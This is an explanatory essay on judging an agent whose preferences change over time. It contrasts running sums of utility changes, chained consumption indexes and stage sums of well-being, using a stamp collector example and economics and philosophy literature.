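# Evaluating an agent whose utility function changes over time: running totals of utility and decision-by-decision evaluation

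## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Economists and decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Most of the theory treats this function as fixed. But people's preferences change, and when they do, it is not obvious how to judge how well someone has done over time. One method scores each gain or loss by the preferences the person had when it happened, then adds up the scores. Another compares only the options available at each decision, without keeping a total. The debate over these and several related methods spans decision theory, welfare economics and the philosophy of well-being.

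*Total Utility is Illusionary* (PlatypusNinja, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary man called Bob, who writes down his total utility in a logbook every night. PlatypusNinja, a pseudonymous contributor, posted it on 15 June 2014 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum, lists the post at −1 points with 21 comments, so it does not seem to have persuaded many of its readers. The example is still a clear one, and the comments include useful scrutiny of it.

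Bob collects stamps. He counts +1 "utilon" (the forum's word for a unit of utility) whenever he adds a stamp to his collection and −1 whenever he removes one. Since he started at zero with an empty album, his total is the number of stamps he owns. Then a cinema opens, Bob finds he likes films, and he counts +10 for each one he sees. On 14 June he stops liking stamps. From that morning he counts −1 for every stamp he adds and +1 for every stamp he removes, while films stay at +10.

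Bob could keep the old entries and go on adding, in which case he will have earned points for acquiring some stamps and more points for throwing the same stamps away. Or he could cross out everything he ever earned from stamps as, in the post's phrase, "false utility". PlatypusNinja holds that neither option is better, because Bob already knows what a stamp or a film is worth to him now, and the sum of past entries does not help him decide. The total does not seem to track how happy he feels, either. PlatypusNinja therefore recommends looking at the utility at stake in each decision and ignoring the total, and recommends the same for governments that choose on behalf of a changing population. The claim is more guarded than the post's title, because it is only that total utility is "usually" not a useful concept and that the decision-by-decision approach is less confusing "in many cases".

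### What the numbers stand for

PlatypusNinja uses "utility function" for whatever produces the +1s and +10s and "total utility" for their sum, and admits to not knowing whether this is standard. It isn't quite standard, because in decision theory a utility function U assigns a number to each alternative. *Preference Change*, a book by Strohmaier and Messerli, states the usual link to preference: an agent prefers A to B exactly when U(A) is larger than U(B), and is indifferent exactly when the two are equal. On that usage, the +1 in Bob's logbook is the difference between the utility of the album with the new stamp and the utility of the album without it.

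The numbers also contain less information than they appear to, because their zero and unit are arbitrary. The LessWrong wiki's entry *utility function* uses an example in which no ice cream has utility 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. An agent who maximises expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, will choose a 70% chance of chocolate (and a 30% chance of nothing) over vanilla for certain, because 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 is more than 5. If 5 is added to every utility, the gamble scores 10.6 and vanilla 10. If the original utilities are doubled instead, the gamble scores 11.2 and vanilla 10. The agent chooses the gamble each time. The relative size of the gaps also stays the same: the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* states that the function is unique only after someone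 has chosen a unit and a zero.

This freedom to rescale does no harm for an agent who keeps one utility function for life, but Bob has had two. Suppose that from 14 June he tripled his scores, writing −3 for each stamp added, +3 for each stamp removed and +30 for each film. He would make the same choices, but every new entry would weigh three times as much against the old ones. His preferences before and after that morning don't determine how many old points a new point is worth. He scored films at 10 throughout, but using them to convert between the two scales requires assuming that a film matters to him exactly as much as it used to. His choices cannot show that, because they only show how much a film matters relative to other things he could have at the time.

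Adding up utility is natural in an older sense of the word. Friedman (2009), in *ambiguity of utility*, explains that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean roughly happiness, and held that people should act to make the sum of it as large as possible. To an economist, an apple has more utility than an orange if you would choose the apple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry traces how the economist's sense displaced the older one. Economists once treated pleasure as the basic quantity and derived preference from it, so that a person prefers X to Y because X yields more utility. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and argued that social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of better and worse. When Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, brought magnitudes back,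 they took preference as basic and built the utility function to represent it.

The two senses can differ, but they are easy to confuse because, as Friedman remarks, we expect people to choose what makes them happy. De Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* argues that a utility function may depend on any feature of the futures an agent foresees, including how many people are in them, and need not depend on what the agent will feel. One commenter there tests this with a choice between two pills. Your best friend is dying. With pill A, he recovers, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. With pill B, he dies, but you will believe that he is well and living far away, and will have pleasant hallucinated talks with him. Most people would presumably pick A. If you do, A has the higher utility in the economist's sense, even though B may well leave you happier.

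*Lessons from economics*, a paper by the philosopher John Broome, describes the same ambiguity in economics. Economists define "utility" in their theory as the value of a function that represents preferences. But when they write a social welfare function, which computes the value of a situation from each person's utility, the word has to mean well-being. Broome complains that people make mistakes by confusing the two meanings.

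A commenter on PlatypusNinja's post suspected that it confuses two meanings of "utility". In decision theory, a utility function covers everything the agent cares about and can affect, including future events, so it makes no sense to ask how much utility the agent is experiencing at a given moment. In classical utilitarianism, utility roughly means happiness. The post seems to draw on both meanings. The reversal on 14 June is a change in what Bob wants, but the post also says that he enjoys the act of watching films. It then criticizes the total for failing to track how happy he is, which is a fault only if the total was supposed to measure happiness.

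The puzzle depends on whether the entries record happiness or preferences. If they record happiness, another commenter's argument applies: if the experienced utility was real, nothing Bob comes to think later can alter it. A better telescope can improve an astronomer's estimate of a nova that exploded a million years ago, but it can't change the nova. Bob may have misjudged how much he enjoyed his stamps, but a change of taste is no reason to cross the enjoyment out. If the entries represent preferences, there is no past quantity of feeling for the logbook to preserve, so Bob needs some other reason to keep the old numbers or drop them. He also needs a way to convert between the old points and the new.

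### States, periods and histories

Even with the meaning of "utility" settled, Bob's entries score different kinds of thing.

Up to 14 June, the stamp score is a property of a state, meaning how things stand at one time. Anybody could work it out on any evening by counting the stamps in the album, without opening the logbook. PlatypusNinja suggests that people bring this picture over from AI design, where a programmer might define a system's total utility as the number of balls it has placed in a bucket and derive the value of each action from that total.

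The +10 for a film, by contrast, attaches to an event, or to the period in which it took place, and nothing in Bob's flat need show the next morning that it happened. The post rejects the idea that Bob values the memory, which would be part of his present state, because he rarely thinks about films once they are over and a hypnotist could supply the memories without the films. If Bob's album burns, a score for the state of his collection drops to zero. The commenter with the telescope instead multiplies the length of each week by the rate at which Bob was gaining utility during it. Under that method, a fire takes nothing away from Bob's lifetime total but lowers the rate at which he adds to it in the weeks that follow.

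One can also score a whole history, the entire sequence of states and events, with a single number. A reason to do so comes up in the comments on *Utility versus Reward function*, a LessWrong post about two ways of specifying an AI system's goals. The post defines reward over sequences of actions and observations, and the agent receives it step by step. It defines utility over worlds, and an agent never "receives" utility. A commenter describes two worlds, the second better than the first, where the only way to get from the first to the second is to kill everyone and replace them with happier people. If utility depends only on the final state, the second world gets the same score whether it was always like that or came about through the killing. The reply in the thread is that utility could depend on the entire history of states. A score for Bob's whole history could count the films he has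 seen without treating them as something he still has. It could also make the value of one film depend on which others he had already seen, which a flat +10 for each visit cannot do.

### What counts as a change of preference

Bob's preferences change by stipulation when he wakes up disliking stamps. A real collector who starts selling may not have changed his preferences. He might have learned that half the album is forged, or moved somewhere with no room for it.

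Strohmaier and Messerli use Leonard Savage's 1954 version of decision theory to separate learning from what they call fundamental preference change. In Savage's theory, an agent assigns utilities to consequences and probabilities to the unknown facts that the consequences depend on. (Savage called those facts "states of the world", which is a different sense of "state" from the one used above.) In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a student is deciding whether to apply to a university. She thinks there is a 40% probability that the university is disposed to accept her. Getting in is worth 20 to her, applying and failing −10, and not applying 0. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she applies.

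If she hears that competition is fierce and lowers the probability to 30%, applying comes to 6 − 7 = −1 and she stays at home. If instead the probability remains at 40% but she has lost some interest in the degree, so that getting in is worth only 10, applying comes to 4 − 6 = −2 and she again stays at home. An observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, but only the loss of interest gives her a new utility function over consequences. The observer could tell the cases apart by seeing how much she would give for a guaranteed place. She would give as much as before if she had only become more pessimistic, but less if she had lost interest.

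Whether fundamental change occurs is disputed. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that it does, against a tradition, strongest among economists, that takes preferences as given. They allow that the traditional view might be right, in which case only our information ever changes, despite appearances.

A change in circumstances can also look like a change in preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. She values the goods as a means to that result. A woman who wants to be comfortable may choose wood in a cold week and bricks after a storm has knocked down her wall, even though her preference for comfort hasn't changed.

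Whether Bob's preferences changed depends on what he wanted in early June. If he already wanted the album gone by the middle of the month, he had one permanent preference, for having stamps before 14 June and being rid of them afterwards, and a single utility function with the date written into it describes him. If he wanted to go on collecting for ever, his preferences did change. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, gives a reason for caution about explaining every change away with a permanent preference. He argues that welfare economists sometimes mistakenly treat something that causes a person to have a preference as one of the things the preference is about. Whatever happened to Bob overnight caused him to dislike stamps, but it does not follow that he had any preference about it beforehand.

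Decision theory also doesn't determine which of Bob's two outlooks is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality, which covers how an agent's attitudes fit together but not which desires are appropriate. Bob was coherent on both 13 and 14 June, so any grounds for calling his old stamp entries "false" have to come from outside the theory.

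Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state at time t is s_t, and the utility function the agent holds at that time is U_t. At each step, the agent holds U_t and makes a choice in state s_t, which leads to state s_{t+1}. Its preferences can change only between choices. Each U_t is a fixed function, and the subscript only marks when the agent holds it. For example, U_5(s_2) is the score that the agent's preferences at time 5 give to the state at time 2.

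Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, different numbers do not by themselves show that preferences have changed. Preferences have changed between t − 1 and t only if no positive number a and no number b make U_t(s) equal to a × U_{t−1}(s) + b for every state s. If we leave the films aside and write n(s) for the number of stamps Bob owns in state s, his utility function is U_t(s) = n(s) before 14 June and U_t(s) = −n(s) from that morning on. Turning the first function into the second requires a = −1, which is not positive, so Bob's preferences have changed. If he has 40 stamps and the empty album stays at zero, the same state scores 40 when he goes to bed the night before and −40 when he wakes up.

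## What a running sum of utility changes measures

Bob writes in his logbook only when he adds a stamp, removes one or sees a film, so it has no entry for the 80 points his album lost overnight. The sum of his entries therefore leaves out any change in the album's score that comes from him changing his mind. We can calculate the omitted amount with a little algebra.

Each stamp entry is a utility increment, U_t(s_{t+1}) − U_t(s_t), which is the change in utility from one step, measured by the utility function Bob holds at that step. The running sum adds up the increments so far, without rescoring earlier ones when his utility function changes.

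### When preferences stay fixed

Suppose an agent keeps a single utility function U and takes three steps, from s_0 to s_1, then to s_2 and s_3. The running sum is

[U(s_1) − U(s_0)] + [U(s_2) − U(s_1)] + [U(s_3) − U(s_2)].

U(s_1) and U(s_2) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave U(s_3) − U(s_0). Likewise, after any number of steps T, the running sum equals U(s_T) − U(s_0), so it depends only on the agent's starting and final states.

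This is why Bob's total matched the number of stamps in his album while he liked stamps. If he buys 60, sells 20 and buys 5 more, his entries add up to 45, which is also the number of stamps in the album.

A commenter on PlatypusNinja's post describes a painter who cares only about reputation at death, measured by the price of the paintings at one last auction. Shortly before the auction, a warehouse fire destroys the paintings. The commenter puts the painter's net utility at zero, because years of owning the paintings and expecting a good sale added nothing. A running sum would also come to zero. If the painter had entered +5 for each of 30 finished paintings, the fire would add an entry of −150.

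### When preferences change

If the agent's preferences change between steps, the same three steps give

[U_0(s_1) − U_0(s_0)] + [U_1(s_2) − U_1(s_1)] + [U_2(s_3) − U_2(s_2)].

The state s_1 still comes in twice, but the agent scores it with U_0 on arriving and with U_1 on leaving, so the two scores no longer cancel. The missing piece is U_1(s_1) − U_0(s_1), the change in the score of s_1 while s_1 itself stayed the same. This is a revaluation term. There is another at s_2, equal to U_2(s_2) − U_1(s_2). If we add both to the three increments, everything drops out except U_2(s_3) − U_0(s_0). For T steps,

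U_{T−1}(s_T) − U_0(s_0) = running sum + the total of U_t(s_t) − U_{t−1}(s_t) for t = 1 to T−1.

The left-hand side is the change in level, which is the final state's score under the last utility function the agent used minus the first state's score under the function it held at the start.

Now suppose that Bob starts with an empty album, adds 100 stamps while he likes them, and removes all 100 after 14 June. He writes +1 a hundred times on the way up and +1 a hundred times on the way down, so his running sum is +200. The album is empty again, and an empty album scores 0 under both of his functions, so the change in level is zero. The revaluation term makes up the difference. On the morning of 14 June, 100 stamps go from a score of 100 to a score of −100, a change of −200. All the other revaluation terms are zero, because Bob's preferences don't change on any other day. (To bring in films,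 the state would need to include a count of the films he has seen. He scores each at 10 throughout, so films add equally to the running sum and to the level, and never need revaluing.)

Bob gets the +200 if he keeps his old entries, one of the two options that PlatypusNinja considers. If he instead crosses out everything he earned from stamps before 14 June, he is left with +100, which is how much better his album is, by his new preferences, than it was on the morning he changed his mind. He could also rescore the old entries with his new function. The hundred purchases then come to −100 and the hundred removals to +100, for a total of zero. This differs from the total after crossing out because rescoring starts the account at the beginning, when the album was empty, and crossing out starts it on 14 June, when the album was full.

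The running sum is path-dependent, meaning that two people who start and finish with the same number of stamps can have different sums. Suppose Bob starts with n_0 stamps, owns m when his taste changes on the morning of 14 June, and finishes with n_T. His entries before the change add up to m − n_0 and his entries after it to m − n_T, so the running sum is 2m − n_0 − n_T. If he starts and finishes with no stamps, the sum is twice the number he owned when his taste changed. It is 200 if he owned 100, 80 if he owned 40, and zero if he owned none.

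In the post, Bob changes his mind only once. But suppose that he starts to like stamps again as soon as the album is empty, and goes through the whole cycle a second time. The empty album scores 0 before and after he changes back, so there is nothing to revalue at that point, and each round adds 200 to the running sum. After ten rounds, the logbook shows +2,000, as much as for 200 visits to the cinema, and Bob has exactly the stamps he had on the first day, which is none. The total has no upper limit. (A dealer who charged Bob a small fee on every stamp could meanwhile leave him steadily poorer, even though he agreed to every trade.)

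Not every pattern of preference change allows this. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), von Weizsäcker studies people whose preferences depend on their past consumption. He considers "improvement sequences", in which a person judges each step to be an improvement at the time. Bob's round trip is an improvement sequence that is circular, meaning that it ends where it began. Von Weizsäcker proves that improvement sequences are never circular if and only if preferences are adaptive, which means, roughly, that people come to favour what they already have. Bob instead stopped liking stamps once he had an album full of them. Von Weizsäcker's 2013 draft, *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, adds that if no improvement sequence is circular, a single fixed function exists that is higher for y than for x whenever an improvement sequence leads from x to y.

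That helps anyone who wants to say that things are getting better while preferences change, but it does not make the running sum path-independent. Suppose an adaptive Bob grows attached to his album, so that a stamp once worth a tenth of a film to him becomes worth three tenths. If films stay at 10 points, he records +100 for collecting 100 stamps and −300 when the album burns. He never judged the fire to be an improvement, so this is not a cycle of improvements, but he is back at an empty album with a running sum of −200.

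### The unit and the zero

All of these totals rely on a point on 14 June being worth the same as a point on 13 June, which Bob's preferences don't guarantee. The table shows his first round trip again, with four ways of writing his utility function from 14 June, where n is the number of stamps in the album. All four represent the same dislike of stamps.

| Function from 14 June | Running sum | Revaluation term | Change in level |
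|---|---|---|---|
| −n | +200 | −200 | 0 |
| 50 − n | +200 | −150 | +50 |
| 200 − n | +200 | 0 | +200 |
| −3n | +400 | −400 | 0 |

Adding a constant to U_t doesn't change the increment, because the constant appears in both U_t(s_{t+1}) and U_t(s_t) and cancels. It does change the revaluation term, which compares a score that includes the constant with one that doesn't. So with 50 − n, Bob appears to finish the year 50 points up, but only because of the added constant. Multiplying the function by 3 triples the increments he earns after 14 June and also changes the revaluation term.

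Bob therefore needs a common unit to add up changes in utility from different times, but he doesn't need a common zero unless he also wants to compare levels. The zero also matters when adding up the levels of successive periods, because moving it adds the same constant to every period and so changes the total more for a longer life. Finding the common unit requires comparing the utilities of Bob's earlier and later selves, which is hard for much the same reason as comparing the utilities of two people.

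A change of unit can distort the running total even if preferences never change. Suppose Bob likes stamps equally all his life, but one day starts recording 3 points per stamp instead of 1. If he collects 100 stamps before that day and loses them after it, his running total is 100 − 300 = −200. This loss comes entirely from the change of unit, since he ends with as many stamps as he started with and likes them as much as before.

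In the third row of the table, Bob's new utility function is 200 − n, so an album of 100 stamps scores 100 both before and after he changes his mind. This makes the revaluation term zero, so the change in level equals the running sum. Choosing the constant in each new function so that the agent's current state keeps its score always gives this result. One can therefore read a running sum as a change in level by assuming that a change of preference is never in itself a gain or a loss. But under this assumption, if Bob repeats the cycle, the empty album must score 0 at the start of the first round, 200 at the start of the second and 400 at the start of the third, even though he wants exactly the same things each time.

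Holding one utility function fixed avoids these conversions. For any single function U*, U*(s_T) − U*(s_0) is positive when an agent with that function prefers the final state to the first, whatever zero and unit we use. But somebody has to pick U*. The choice makes no difference for Bob's round trip, because he ends in the state where he started, so every function gives zero.

### Chained measures of consumption

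Economists run into the same problem when they measure how far a country's living standards have risen. Prices, incomes and tastes change over the decades, and official statisticians usually deal with this by chaining, which means comparing each period with the one before it, weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending at the time, and linking the results. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2021; final version in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023) analyses what such measures capture when tastes change.

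With continuous data, the change in the logarithm of chained real consumption is

Δ log Y = ∫ Σ_i b_it d log c_it,

where c_it is the quantity of good i at time t and b_it is its share of the consumer's budget. This is a Divisia index, and it resembles Bob's logbook. The budget shares reflect what people value at the time, so the index adds up many small gains and losses, each weighted by the tastes of its own moment. In mathematical terms it is an integral along a route through prices and quantities, which is why Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, pays particular attention to whether the result depends on the route.

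The increments cancel, as they did for Bob before 14 June, if preferences are stable (tastes don't change) and homothetic, meaning that a consumer who prefers one basket to another still does so when both baskets double in size. With homothetic preferences, people who face the same prices divide their spending in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. There is then a utility function whose logarithm rises by exactly Σ_i b_it d log c_it at each moment, so the total depends only on the first and last baskets. If tastes change, this is no longer true, for the same reason as when Bob changed his mind. If preferences are stable but not homothetic, the problem is that the unit changes, as it did when Bob began to write 3 points per stamp, because a 1% rise in consumption isn't worth the same amount of utility at every point along the way.

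Suppose a household spends 100 a week on tea and coffee, with 20% going on coffee whatever the prices are. Coffee doubles in price. The chained price index rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%, so measured real consumption falls by 13%. The household then comes to prefer coffee and spends 80% of its budget on it. Measured real consumption stays the same because prices and income haven't changed. Coffee now returns to its old price, and with a weight of 80% this raises measured real consumption by a factor of 2^0.8, or 74%. Finally, the household goes back to preferring tea. Every price, quantity and taste is the same as at the start, yet chained real consumption is 52% higher, because 2^0.8 divided by 2^0.2 is about 1.52. After five such rounds, it would be eight times its original level.

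National accountants call this kind of result chain drift. It can also arise because real data are collected at intervals, so an index calculated from them only approximates the continuous one. Better data would not remove the drift in the tea and coffee household's case, because the calculation above already assumes perfect data.

### Holding one set of tastes fixed

The alternative is to judge the whole period by a single set of preferences. The theory of the cost of living traditionally assumed that a consumer's tastes stayed the same. Fisher and Shell extended it to changing tastes in a 1968 essay. They write that practical questions about the cost of living are "answered with reference to current, not base-year tastes" (quoted in Baqaee and Burstein).

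Baqaee and Burstein take the same view. They ask by what proportion a consumer's old income would have to change, at the old prices, for someone with today's tastes to be indifferent between the old budget and today's. This measure, called an equivalent variation, never compares the utility of one set of tastes with the utility of another. They explain why that matters in an earlier revision of the paper. We can't meaningfully compare the utility someone got from cartoons as a child with the utility she gets from coffee as an adult, because nobody chooses how old to be, so no choice reveals which utility is greater. But we can ask which of two budgets she would prefer at a given age.

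In the tea and coffee example, the equivalent variation for the full cycle is zero because the first and last budgets are the same. If we stop halfway, when coffee has doubled in price and the household has come to like it, the equivalent variation depends on which tastes we use. The price rise is equivalent to losing 43% of the household's old income if we use its new tastes, and 13% if we use its old ones. The change in chained consumption depends on when tastes change relative to the price rise, even though the household ends up with the same prices and tastes in every case. Chained consumption falls by 13% if the price rises first, by 43% if tastes change first, and by 29% if coffee's share climbs steadily from 20% to 80% as the price rises.

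Baqaee and Burstein prove a general version of this. The gap between their welfare measure and chained consumption depends on how actual budget shares differ from those that a consumer with today's tastes and standard of living would have chosen at each past set of prices. These differences matter only where prices changed. The two measures agree for every path of prices and incomes only if preferences are both stable and homothetic. For small changes, chained consumption gives approximately half weight to shifts in spending caused by changing tastes or rising incomes, while the welfare measure gives them full weight. The weight is half because chaining includes these shifts gradually, as they happen. In the steady case above, for example, coffee's average share was 50%, halfway between the old 20% and the new 80%.

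Unlike a chained index, the fixed-tastes measure requires working out what today's consumer would have bought at prices from decades ago. Baqaee and Burstein show that this takes today's budget shares and the elasticities of substitution, which describe how readily people switch between goods when relative prices change, but not a history of how tastes changed.

### How large the gap is

Their longest-run estimate is of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour, capital and other inputs does not explain. The chained measure for 61 private-sector industries in the United States grew by 60% from 1947 to 2014, while spending shifted towards services and other industries where productivity grew slowly. With every industry held at its 1947 size, growth would have been 78%. If changing tastes and rising incomes account for the whole shift, growth for welfare purposes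 was about 46% measured by 2014 preferences (the paper's introduction gives 47%) and 78% by 1947 preferences.

The 46% is one end of a range. If people shifted their spending only because relative prices changed, the correct figure is the chained 60%. If prices were only part of the reason, the answer is between the two. The calculation also combines the effects of changing tastes and rising incomes, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from taste change alone.

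For the short run, Baqaee and Burstein used purchase records from about 40,000 to 60,000 American panel members between 2004 and 2019, mostly for groceries and other everyday goods, identified by barcode. People's tastes tended to move towards products whose prices were rising, so standard price indexes understated inflation, judged by 2019 tastes, by about 1 percentage point between 2018 and 2019 and by 4.3 points over the whole period. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 4.5, taken from other studies, and a higher elasticity would make the understatement larger. They also cover only products that stayed on sale throughout each comparison. In the earlier revision, Baqaee and Burstein estimated the understatement at about half a point for the one year and 4 points for the whole period, so the one-year figure seems less reliable.

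The closest parallel to Bob's round trip comes from a simulation of the Covid-19 recession. Baqaee and Burstein fitted a model of the American economy to the falls in working hours and the shifts in consumer spending between January and May 2020. In the version where producers find it hardest to substitute one input for another, the fall in what the economy could produce was worth 16.2% by pre-Covid tastes and 10.1% by post-Covid tastes. Chained consumption can match either number, depending on whether production or tastes changed first. If tastes change before production both on the way into the recession and on the way out, chained consumption falls by about 10% and then rises by about 16%. It finishes as much as 6% above where it began, even though every price and quantity is back at its old value. This sequence is possible in the model, but nobody has shown that American statistics drifted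 by 6%. With easier substitution, the two figures are 10.8% and 9.0%, so the order of events would matter much less.

Some economists have tried to compare utility across a change of tastes. As Baqaee and Burstein describe it, a 2020 paper by Redding and Weinstein treats a stronger taste for a good as if the good had become cheaper. Spending data show how tastes for different goods changed relative to each other, but not whether people now get more or less out of goods in general. Redding and Weinstein therefore assume that the taste changes average out to zero, which is the same kind of choice as choosing between −n and 200 − n for Bob. In a 2023 working paper from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Problem with Normalizing Preferences that Change in a Cost-of-Living Index*, Kurtzon argues that recent proposals to correct price indexes for changing preferences have a fundamental problem.

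### What Bob can learn from his total

If Bob stops on the morning of 14 June, with 100 stamps he no longer likes, his running sum is +100. By his old preferences he is 100 points better off than when he started, and by his new ones he is 100 points worse off. The running sum matches his old preferences only because he made every entry while he held them. If he then empties the album, the total rises to +200, even though both utility functions rate his final position the same as his first. So a rising total is not evidence that Bob is better off.

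Each entry records how far Bob moved things in the direction he wanted at the time. Suppose he has a cousin who dislikes stamps at first and likes them later. While the cousin dislikes them, an aunt gives him 100 stamps that he can't refuse. After he comes to like them, a thief takes them all. Like Bob, the cousin starts and ends with an empty album, but his running sum is −200. Most of us would presumably prefer Bob's year to his cousin's, and comparing the first and last albums can't explain why.

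But the running sum explains it only if we believe that it is good for people to get what they want when they want it, even if they later stop wanting it. We also need a common unit before we can say how much better Bob's year was, or compare it with the year of someone who gained on some days and lost on others. And Bob can't tell from a good record of getting what he wanted whether his present situation is better than his old one. He has to compare the two situations with a single utility function, and with 100 unwanted stamps in the album, his old and new functions rank them in opposite orders.

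## Adding up how well each period of a life went

One explanation for why Bob's year seems better than his cousin's is that Bob had more good days. He spent the spring with an album he liked, while his cousin spent months with one he disliked.

To turn this into a measure, we can give each period t a stage utility w_t, meaning how good that period was for the person living through it. The stage sum adds these up:

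stage sum = w_1 + w_2 + … + w_T.

The running sum adds changes, while the stage sum adds levels. Suppose someone's well-being over five years is 2, 6, 6, 6 and 2. The changes are +4, 0, 0 and −4, which sum to zero, and the levels sum to 22. If the good spell lasts thirteen years instead of three, the changes still sum to zero, but the levels sum to 82. The stage sum grows because it counts each change once in every period from the change onward. In the five-year case, a life at 2 throughout would total 10. The rise of 4 counts in each of the last four years and adds 16, and the fall of 4 counts only in the last year and subtracts 4, which gives 22.

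Bob's logbook doesn't account for duration. He writes +100 for collecting 100 stamps whether he then enjoys them for a week or thirty years.

The stage sum can also accommodate his change of taste. His new tastes can raise or lower the stage utility of the days after 14 June, but, as the commenter with the telescope argued, they give him no reason to rescore what he enjoyed in April. The method works only if we can put a number on each period and adding the numbers makes sense.

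### When adding moments is justified

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that continually records a person's pleasure as a curve. The person's happiness between two dates is the area between the curve and the zero line. If u(t) is the height of the curve at time t, the area is ∫ u(t) dt, which is a stage sum with very short periods.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, quote Edgeworth's proposal and work out what it assumes. They call the height of the curve instant utility and distinguish it from the utility economists infer from choices. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so every morning he is indifferent between the toasters, although his mornings with the faulty one are worse.

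Kahneman and colleagues start from three conditions. Adding a stretch of neutral experience to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged. Raising instant utility at some moment never lowers the total. Replacing a stretch of experience with a better one improves the whole episode, whatever comes before or after. They prove that these conditions hold exactly when we can rank episodes by ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where v is a nondecreasing function with v(0) = 0.

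The function v is needed because people's ratings may show only which of two moments was more pleasant, not by how much. If v leaves the ratings unchanged, one hour rated 8 and two hours rated 4 tie at 8. If v takes square roots, the longer episode scores higher, 4 to about 2.8, and if v squares the ratings, the shorter one scores higher, 64 to 32. A further condition removes the need for v. It requires that raising instant utility by the same amount, for the same length of time, in two episodes doesn't change which is better. Episodes can then be ranked by Edgeworth's plain area.

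Order therefore doesn't matter. A holiday that starts badly and ends well scores the same as that holiday in reverse, because the total depends only on how long the person spends at each level. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems in this neutrality about time and in the condition that we can judge each stretch separately.

The separate-stretches condition would clearly fail for activities. Whether a strenuous walk or a book makes a better afternoon depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues answer that they are adding up instant utilities, and a tired person's rating of the walk will already be lower. That answer deals with any effect of the morning that someone feels in the afternoon, but not with cases where the order of events matters in itself, as it does for people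 who think an improving life is better than a declining one.

The theory also needs the scale to stay the same throughout. Kahneman and colleagues accept that it probably doesn't between infancy and adulthood. This is less of a problem for Bob, because what pleased him changed over the year, but what a given degree of pleasure felt like needn't have. He can also check the scale against a fixed point, the state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. People can recognise this state much as they can recognise water that feels neither hot nor cold. If you keep one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both eventually feel neutral, so different temperatures can produce the same neutral feeling.

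Bob shouldn't rely on his memory to estimate the total, though. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. People seem to judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its end, and to give its length little or no weight. These were short episodes with no mixture of pleasure and pain, so the pattern may not carry over to a year of stamp collecting. But if Bob decides in July that his spring wasn't very good, his judgment is weak evidence about how good it was at the time.

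### What zero has to mean

If two lives differ in length, the stage sum depends heavily on where zero is. In *Aggregating utility across time*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2024) compares a life of eleven periods at 1 with a life of a single period at 10. The long life scores 11 and the short one 10. If we subtract 2 from every period, which makes no difference to an ordinary utility function, the long life scores −11 and the short one 8.

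Subtracting c from every period lowers the long life's total by 11c and the short life's by only c, so the long life's lead of 1 becomes 1 − 10c. Any c above 0.1 reverses the ranking. If the lives were equally long, both totals would fall by the same amount and the ranking would not change.

A stage sum therefore can't use utilities whose zero is arbitrary, which rules out utility functions that only represent preferences. Zero has to mark a period that is no better or worse for the person than not having it at all. In Kahneman and colleagues' theory, the neutral experience sets this zero for pleasure. Once zero is fixed this way, subtracting 2 implies that the eleven periods at 1 were bad, so it is no longer a harmless change of scale.

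Schwarz has another objection, which applies even if utility has a meaningful zero. A life in which every period is barely tolerable, but still slightly above zero, has a higher total than a short, happy life if it lasts long enough. Schwarz, who is discussing both how to plan a series of choices and how to judge lives morally, thinks that preferring the short life is neither irrational nor immoral. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, compares fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love with an indefinite number of years in which every day contains a few small pleasures and nothing is bad. He does not believe that the second life would be better for him.

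Averaging avoids both difficulties, but Schwarz shows that it gives worse answers elsewhere. Subtracting 2 from every period lowers every average by 2, so the ranking doesn't change, and a drab life has a low average however long it lasts. But a long life at −10 throughout averages −10 and a short life at −11 averages −11, so averaging favours the long, terrible life over one that is only slightly worse while it lasts and is soon over. If the long life has fifty periods and the short life has one, their totals are −500 and −11.

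His other example is a life of six periods at 10, which we can extend in one of two ways:

| Extension | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One period at −5 | 55 | about 7.9 |
| Three periods at 3 | 69 | about 7.7 |

Averaging ranks the miserable ending above the three tolerable periods. It also counts any extra period below the average so far as a loss, so by this measure a person whose life has averaged 10 would be worse off for living another happy year at 9. Schwarz allows that someone might have such preferences but denies that rationality requires them.

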